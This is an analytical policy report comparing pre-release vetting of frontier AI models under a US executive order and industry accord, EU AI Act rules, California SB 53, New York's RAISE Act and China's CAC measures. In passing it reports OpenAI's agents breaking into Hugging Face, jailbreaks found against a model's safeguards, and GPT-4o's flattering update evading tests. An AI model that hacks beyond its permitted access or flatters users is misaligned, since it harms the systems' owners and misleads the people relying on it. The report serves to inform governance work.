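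The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer can't train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on tests it hasn't seen, and attackers might learn from a published list what the government fears most. But secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether the NSA director holds every company to the same threshold. Because the clause covers only hacking, a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

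The NSA director's decision does not oblige a developer to do anything. Clause (b) tells officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government early access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will also get early access. The government must protect the developer's secrets while it has access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that keeping a collection of sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It also points out that the process will miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part or if the review is too short.

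Clause (c) says that Section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot rely on Section 3 to block a model, but they keep their powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those against Anthropic ten days later. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* adds that the administration gave up little, because courts would have quickly stopped a licensing scheme that Congress had not authorised.

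A later section states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA director has misjudged its model cannot use the order to sue.

### When the 30 days end

The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", which implies that the government is the first such partner. News reports often said instead that the 30 days came before public release. WBOC, for example, wrote of vetting models "for up to a month before their public release". Just Security noted the mistake soon after the order was signed.

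If a developer wants its partners to have a model on 1 October, it could give the government access from 1 September. The order doesn't say when the public would get the model, so the partners might have it two weeks or six months before the public does. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a week and still follow the text.

GPT-5.6 went through the same sequence before the framework existed, with about a month for officials and then two weeks for partners. The total delay was about two weeks longer than the 30 days someone might have expected.

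Just Security warns that the government and a developer could keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely. The order allows this, but the developer would have to agree, and a company that has spent billions on a model usually wants to sell it widely. A long head start for favoured companies is a more realistic worry. The order does not define a trusted partner, and the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming one.

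The early access has a defensive purpose. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. This resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing, with the government helping to choose who gets early access.

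### The abandoned May draft

In early May, the administration was considering a stronger version of the order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*. Some officials wanted the government to have first access but no power to block a release, and the final order is closest to their position.

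Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event. He disliked the text and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials had already described that draft as a voluntary collaboration, so the clearest known change in the final order is the shorter review. CGTN (2026) reports that the draft gave the government up to 90 days, companies had pushed for 14, and 30 was the compromise.

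The companies' objection to a 90-day review had some merit. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only 69 days after it began the preview of GPT-5.6, so full reviews of the two models would have overlapped. But a month-long review gives defenders little time to fix the flaws a new model finds, as the backlog from Mythos Preview had shown.

Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever because their models were becoming too powerful, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Anthropic publicly supported the final version.

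### What the August framework contains

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over the framework with staff from selected companies.

People briefed at those meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials from several offices would carry out the 30-day review. The government would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible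 to the planned release version. This should avoid the problem with GPT-4, when outside testers examined early versions that the public never used.

This definition is narrower than the order's in one respect. Clause (a) applies to AI models in general, but the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials also specified that nothing in the framework restricts these models after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption and noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. The Daily Signal (2026) reported that officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open models.

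Defenders of the exemption usually argue that many of the best open models are Chinese. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that a voluntary American process "was never going to be the right tool" for them. That explains why officials would not expect Moonshot or Alibaba to submit models, but American companies publish weights too. Testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. A voluntary review would not have stopped an American developer from publishing.

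### Keeping the framework private

The order classified the hacking tests and the threshold but not the framework. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) observed that the public and much of the industry therefore did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

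The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework than for the tests. An attacker would learn little useful from the rules on how a company submits a model or how officials choose partners. But a company that has not seen the rules has less reason to volunteer. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports this concern in the industry. Most of the companies left out probably have no model strong enough to be covered, but if one of them made a sudden advance, it would have to decide whether to join a process it knew only from news reports.

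In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations from the left and the right in asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) relays their argument in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*: secrecy helps the biggest developers while everyone else has to work without seeing the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders could not find out, including whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

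### Who gets a model early, and who tests it

In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could have early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies now needed government approval for the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. The White House replied that participation was voluntary and that it did not approve releases.

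That reply does not address the main claim, which was about partners. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, but their account fits what had happened in June, when Commerce listed the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and officials reviewed OpenAI's first customers. Their account also goes beyond the order, under which a developer and the government choose the partners together. Either side can reject a name, but the developer can also leave the process and pick its own partners. If CNBC's sources are right, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer felt free to do that.

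The order also reduced the standing of the government's most experienced testers. Some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, but it was unclear whether it could still share its findings with the public. By November it had stopped publishing its research. Involving the NSA is sensible because its staff know more about real attacks. But CAISI's predecessor had published its methods, scores and margins of error for Sonnet and o1, which let outsiders find mistakes.

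UK AISI was the other government body with a record of publishing such results. In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which had helped to make the request about GPT-5.6, asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give their new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior American official who told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

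The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. The administration had reportedly dropped the request by October. In August, Britain had not answered repeated requests for comment on the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

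The White House's reason would justify a short delay, since a foreign government with a strong hacking model could find flaws in American systems before anyone repaired them. It is a weaker reason for leaving UK AISI out until after a launch, when any customer can use the model. UK AISI had found ways past the safeguards of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Without its testing before launch, a developer is more likely to release a model with weak safeguards without knowing it.

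### The September accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four parts: controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems, assessments by outsiders, and an independent board committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

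On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. If that is right, OpenAI already had staff who could see the danger but lacked the power to make the company act, so the authority of the monitoring staff matters more than their number.

Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a route to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Londoño, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had also welcomed the June order's voluntary approach.

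Trump followed up by announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is among its leaders, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models.

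The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
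| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

These commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December, release a new model the next day and meet every deadline. But the auditors may be useful, because they could examine a developer's practices over time, whereas the government's review under the order covers one model for up to a month.

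### Which models have gone through the process

By early December the accord had public deadlines, but the review of individual models was as hard to follow as in August. The best public evidence about later models is the September request, which indicates that US officials intended to review Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It does not show that they finished those reviews or that the NSA director designated any of the three models as covered.

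OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first and to paying customers within days, the same sequence as in the executive order. OpenAI's own policy also allows staged releases, so the sequence alone doesn't show that the government was involved, but the official's remark about "every new frontier model" suggests it was. There is no similar public evidence for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although Google had commented on the draft framework and has a testing agreement with CAISI.

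Neither the order nor the known parts of the framework require anyone to announce that a review took place. Without an announcement, a customer can't tell whether NSA specialists spent 30 days attacking a model or its developer never submitted it for review.

### Is this licensing in practice?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the government now licenses AI models in practice. Conner accepts that no single step created a licence. But the administration set a secret threshold, helped choose who gets models early, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and then had OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 until officials reportedly cleared it. Companies that have seen this will not treat the next request as optional.

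The order's text does not support the claim that it creates a licensing system. Under such a system, a company normally needs permission in advance, officials can refuse it, and the company faces a penalty for going ahead without it. Section 3 contains none of these features, and clause (c) disclaims them. However, the text matters less if officials can get the same result by other means.

In the Fable 5 episode, the penalty was export controls. The Commerce Department acted after the release because of a particular jailbreak, not because Anthropic had skipped a review, so the episode alone shows only a power to recall a model. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department linked the penalty to the voluntary process when he warned developers who did not follow it.

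The release of GPT-5.6 was much closer to advance permission. Altman announced a "limited preview instead of the open access launch we were planning on", and called it bad news. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives said at the time that the voluntary framework did not yet exist. OpenAI was therefore following a request that had no written rules, two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The White House denied that it had given permission, but the denial does not explain why officials reviewed the customer list.

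Just Security explains the companies' cooperation differently, arguing that the largest developers gain from a process they helped to design because the government's trust sets them apart from smaller competitors. This fits their support for the order and their early access to the framework, but it fits less well with OpenAI's public objection to the limit in June. The companies probably have both motives. A source told Axios that they take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which is consistent with either.

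Conner goes too far in claiming that the administration determines the standards models must meet before release. The known threshold determines which models count as covered, and no official has described a standard that a model must meet to be released. The September launches are also evidence against a general licensing system. The request to keep Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models from British testers until after a US review suggests that US agencies had not finished reviewing them by 22 September. If so, both companies released models to the public without waiting for the result, and nobody has reported a penalty. The evidence supports the narrower claim that officials had an informal veto over GPT-5.6 in June and could probably exercise one again, but they do not appear to approve every major release.

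It is also unclear who would hold such a veto. KEYT reported in June that AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge, and the number of candidate agencies has since grown.

| Body | Part under the order | What it has done in practice |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Its director decides whether a model is covered | Reviewed Amazon's findings about Fable 5 |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on the threshold and the framework | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and developers to put US tests before UK AISI's |
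| Commerce Department | Advises through NIST | Restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5; tests models through CAISI |
| Treasury | Helps lead the design of the framework | Its secretary urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| Super Intelligence Force | None | Agreed deadlines with the companies for auditors and controls |

Any of the first four could make a request that a developer would find hard to refuse, but none is formally responsible for deciding whether a model is ready. In that respect, an informal veto is worse for developers than a licensing system. A licensing agency usually has to publish its criteria and explain refusals, and a court can overturn its decisions. A company that delays a model at an official's request has made a voluntary choice, so it has no decision to appeal.

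Conner's most alarming example is that the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that it has done so. But because officials have published neither the list of early-access partners nor the criteria for choosing them, the Democratic committee would have no way to find out.

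## The European Union and California: a report to the regulator, without prior approval

Under the US executive order of June 2026, companies take part in reviews voluntarily, and officials have kept the detailed rules private. The European Union and California have public rules and compulsory reporting, but a developer does not need permission to release a model. The developer tests the model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and gives its reasons by launch day. The EU can later order the model off the market. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, the state can fine a developer that breaks the reporting rules or its own published safety policy, but it cannot block a release.

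### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's guidance, the developer must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model.

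The Act states these duties briefly. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail how a developer can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time and could improve safety if enough companies adopted it.

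Most leading Western developers have signed the Code. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among those that accepted all of it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, a choice it announced in July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta rejected the whole Code as too restrictive. TechInformed found no Chinese company on the early list of signatories.

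Under the Code, a developer writes a general safety framework with measurable levels of risk. The developer must consider four dangers for every model: loss of human control, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for errors such as failing to draw out the model's full abilities in testing. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then assess the risks again. The Code's suggested safeguards include releasing a model in stages and withholding its weights at first.

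So the developer still decides, much as it does under OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies. The main difference is that the developer must explain its decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

### When the AI Office gets the report

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, goes on sale in the EU on Monday 1 February 2027, and its developer is new to the Code. The table gives the latest date for each step.

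| Date | What the developer does | What the AI Office has |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Gives outside evaluators the model, if it allows them 20 business days | Notice that the model is coming |
| 18 January | Approves its safety framework | Notice that the model is coming |
| 25 January | Sends the framework | The developer's general policy |
| 1 February | Launches Heron and sends its Model Report, or an interim version | The full case for release, or part of it |
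| 22 February | Sends the full report, if it was late | The full case for release |

The developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead, but it can leave out the detailed test results. For up to three weeks, the AI Office might therefore have the developer's conclusion without most of the evidence.

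A lot can happen to a frontier model in that time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so a report that used the whole extension would have been due on 30 June. By then the US government had forced the model offline and was lifting its controls. There is no evidence that Anthropic asked for an extension.

### What the report must contain

A Model Report covers much the same subjects as a system card, but the developer has less freedom to choose what to include. The developer must provide every test result relevant to the systemic risks and explain how staff ran and scored the tests, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the model's scores compare with people's. The developer must also compare the risk from the model at full ability to the risk when safeguards are in place.

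The developer must justify its decision in detail and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic does not say what result would have changed its mind. A developer could still name conditions so vague that they would never clearly occur, and the AI Office would have to notice and object.

For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five samples of what the model received and produced. The samples must be random, so the developer can't pick the most flattering ones. But if a fault in the test spoiled 10% of the runs, five random samples would have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing it. With 50 samples, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a decision depends heavily on one test.

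The report must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and describe how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. The developer can redact the AI Office's copy only if national security laws require it. It couldn't redact material for commercial sensitivity, which was Anthropic's reason for keeping METR's full assessment from a British parliamentary committee.

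The public gets much less information. Signatories must publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

### Outside evaluators

A signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders test the model before release, with two exceptions. It can skip outside testing if the new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, for example because it scores no higher on simple benchmarks. It can also do so if it searched early for testers and found no one suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

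The evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the developer. They should get adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

Recent testing periods have often been shorter than that. UK AISI had a little over two days with Fable 5. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 15 working days after getting access. Some testers need less time because they already have suitable tests, and the Code's wording allows for this. But UK AISI had not finished its work on Fable 5 when the model launched.

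The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) assessed eight companies, including Meta and three Chinese developers, against the Code's rule. The comparison is useful because outsiders can apply the rule even to companies that never agreed to it.

Signatories must also give outside evaluators free access after launch, again with an exception for models no riskier than earlier ones. A company normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. These limits are considerably better than the veto Anthropic had over METR's review of its August report.

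### Keeping the report up to date

A developer must revise the report when it has reason to believe its justification for releasing the model no longer holds. The reasons can include a serious incident, a better testing method, or new tools that make the model more capable. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to send the update to the AI Office.

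For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a stronger one will replace it within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

These rules cover changes in a model's behaviour as well as its abilities, so they could apply to an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025, which fell outside OpenAI's own framework. The Code would have required OpenAI to consider whether the update affected the risk of manipulation. OpenAI might well have decided that the update did not, because its tests had failed to detect the model's flattery.

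### What the AI Office can do with a report

The duties for developers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them came into force a year later, on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the EU's later plan to delay other parts of the Act did not directly affect these powers. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the powers by article.

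| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, and demand access to it if necessary |
| 93 | Require a developer to correct a problem, including by restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer |

If a report has suspicious gaps, the AI Office could demand more documents, then test the model itself, and finally require stronger safeguards or a withdrawal. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be liable just for refusing to provide information. Stan also writes that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. However, the Act does not require developers to wait for the result.

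On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Mätzler describes the earlier approach as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to be ready.

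The Commission took a harder tone after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and other incidents followed. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it is new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with specific incidents. The known measures are still much milder, and no order to restrict or withdraw a frontier model has been reported.

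The Hugging Face break-in also raised doubts about whether the Commission was learning of incidents in time. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post. Under the Code, a developer must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious hacking incident. If Benifei is right, OpenAI may have missed that deadline, or it may have announced the incident before the five days were up. Either way, the Commission could not yet have fined it, because the break-in happened in July.

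Staffing is another problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. A small unit can read a Model Report and question weak arguments, but it will struggle to repeat the tests for every major release.

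### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it decides on safeguards. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, so a company that considers only the disasters covered by that policy won't satisfy the law.

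California's SB 53 requires every covered developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. They can put all this in a system card. The law does not require outside testing, so a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

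Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also privately send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. This is one of SB 53's most useful provisions because companies often use their strongest models for weeks or months before releasing them, and Europe's Model Report is not due until a model goes on the market. But the office gets only a summary, and SB 53 gives it no power to make the company stop using the model.

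Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the law as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, or breaks its own framework. That is a small penalty for these companies. One with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, while Europe's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would equal 11 days' revenue. For such a company, publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may matter more than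 the fine.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection is strongest for statements that are technically true but unhelpful, such as Anthropic's public description in August 2026 of how much AI had sped up its research. METR could criticise the wording because Anthropic had let it see the private report, whereas someone who had only the public report would have had no reason to question the description.

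### The Carnegie report and the next steps

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, presented SB 53 as a blueprint for producing evidence about AI. A year later, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examined how to carry it out. Its title comes from a principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under that principle, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and then checks their claims.

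The Carnegie report supports this approach and calls SB 53 a critical first step, but it says California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state must also prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials still have to decide basic matters, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and which incident reports need attention first.

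These findings are more useful for making the law work than for judging whether it has made any release safer. They also show how few people have the relevant expertise. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

In September 2026 Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, policies that go beyond disclosure: compulsory independent checks, auditors inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider reporting of incidents. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that current Californian law sets no standard a frontier model must meet before release. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down, but Newsom vetoed it.

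### New York's amended law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The original bill would have set a condition for release by barring developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law does not include that ban.

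| | European Union | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document at launch | Private Model Report from signatories of the Code | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

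New York is stricter than California about incidents and will have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That could make verification easier than in California, where an emergency agency has to do the work alongside its other duties. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on those of the other two states. KPMG (2026) suggests that such laws could become a national standard in practice, although the federal government may challenge them and Congress is considering its own bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

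### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of a release

A reporting deadline could change cases like that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a short document with test results and safety information. It published one about three weeks later, but outside experts complained that it had too little detail for them to judge the model's risks.

Google explained that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that such releases let the company offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before a full launch. She said that Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Her argument is reasonable for a trial with a few hundred testers but much weaker for a model that ordinary users could already try, because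 a dangerous answer can do them the same harm whether or not the model is labelled experimental.

Neither the European nor the Californian rules applied at the time. Under the Code, Google would have had to send the AI Office a Model Report on the day of the March release, if that release counted as placing the model on the EU market. With the longest extension, the full report would have been due on 15 April, around the time that Google published its brief model card. The AI Office would have received far more detail than the public did, but the deadline would not have guaranteed that the public received any information sooner.

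SB 53 would have been more useful to the public if the release counted as a deployment. The law doesn't count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. Google could have argued that an experimental release fit this exclusion because it wanted feedback. That argument should fail once a company offers the model to the public as a working product, but the wording is open to some dispute, so a company might be able to postpone its report by calling the launch something else.

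### Does a report at launch come too late?

The best argument for reporting without approval is that it keeps responsibility clear. If Heron turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't say that a regulator approved it. With GPT-5.6, the US government's informal role made it less clear who was responsible. Under the European system, the company is responsible for its decision and the reasons it gives, and the Commission is responsible for what it does afterwards.

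The other advantage is speed. An approval system would make every launch wait while a small office judged new risks with unreliable tests. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Reporting also seems to have caused few delays so far. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. About 11% reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK.

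*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers attributed most of the regulatory delays to the EU's data protection law and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. The study ended before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models, so it is weaker evidence about what will happen now.

A report that arrives on launch day is too late for the AI Office to shape the launch, but the duty to report can still influence what the developer does beforehand. A company that knows it must hand over random samples and outsiders' reports has a reason to fix problems before it writes them down. Outside evaluators also work before the release, and SecureBio's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to change the model with no regulator involved. But this depends on the developer taking the findings seriously. A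 duty to report UK AISI's progress against Fable 5's safeguards would not have made Anthropic wait for the result.

The delay matters less if the release can be reversed. The AI Office could read a report in the first week after release, find a serious gap and have a hosted model switched off, though it could not undo harm done in the meantime. Risking that harm for the sake of faster releases may be acceptable when the likely harms are small, but it is not acceptable for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

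Reporting at launch works worst for models with published weights. The Code sets the same deadline for them as for hosted models, so the AI Office could receive its first full account of the risks after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. China requires registration before a public release, which gives officials a chance to object. The EU could keep its current deadline for hosted models but ask for the Model Report several weeks earlier when a developer plans to publish the weights.

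## China: security assessment and registration before public release

Chinese officials test a public AI service before it launches, whereas the EU's AI Office may not see the full case for a release until weeks afterwards. Companies need acceptance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before they can offer most chatbots and image generators to the public. The CAC has run something close to a licensing system since 2023, though the White House denies that it licenses models itself. The Chinese tests mainly cover what a model says, and a developer that only publishes a model's weights appears not to need the CAC's acceptance.

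### What the 2023 measures cover

The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, officials can order it to suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked.

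The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore use its strongest model internally for months without filing anything, whereas California asks for a summary of the risks.

The measures don't mention published weights. They regulate services, including those that other companies' software can call, so a developer that uploads a file and runs no service seems to fall outside them. Anyone who then built a public chatbot on those weights would have to file it. If this reading is right, China exempts published weights from its checks even though, unlike a service, they can't be withdrawn after release.

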